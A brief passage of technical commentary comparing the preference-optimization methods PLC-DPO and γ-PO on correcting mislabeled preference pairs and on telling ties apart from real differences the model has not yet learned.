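PLC-DPO could in principle correct the confident but wrong answer, because the model's other training pairs may contradict the label. But neither PLC-DPO nor γ-PO has outside information to distinguish a tie from a real difference that the model hasn't learned yet.
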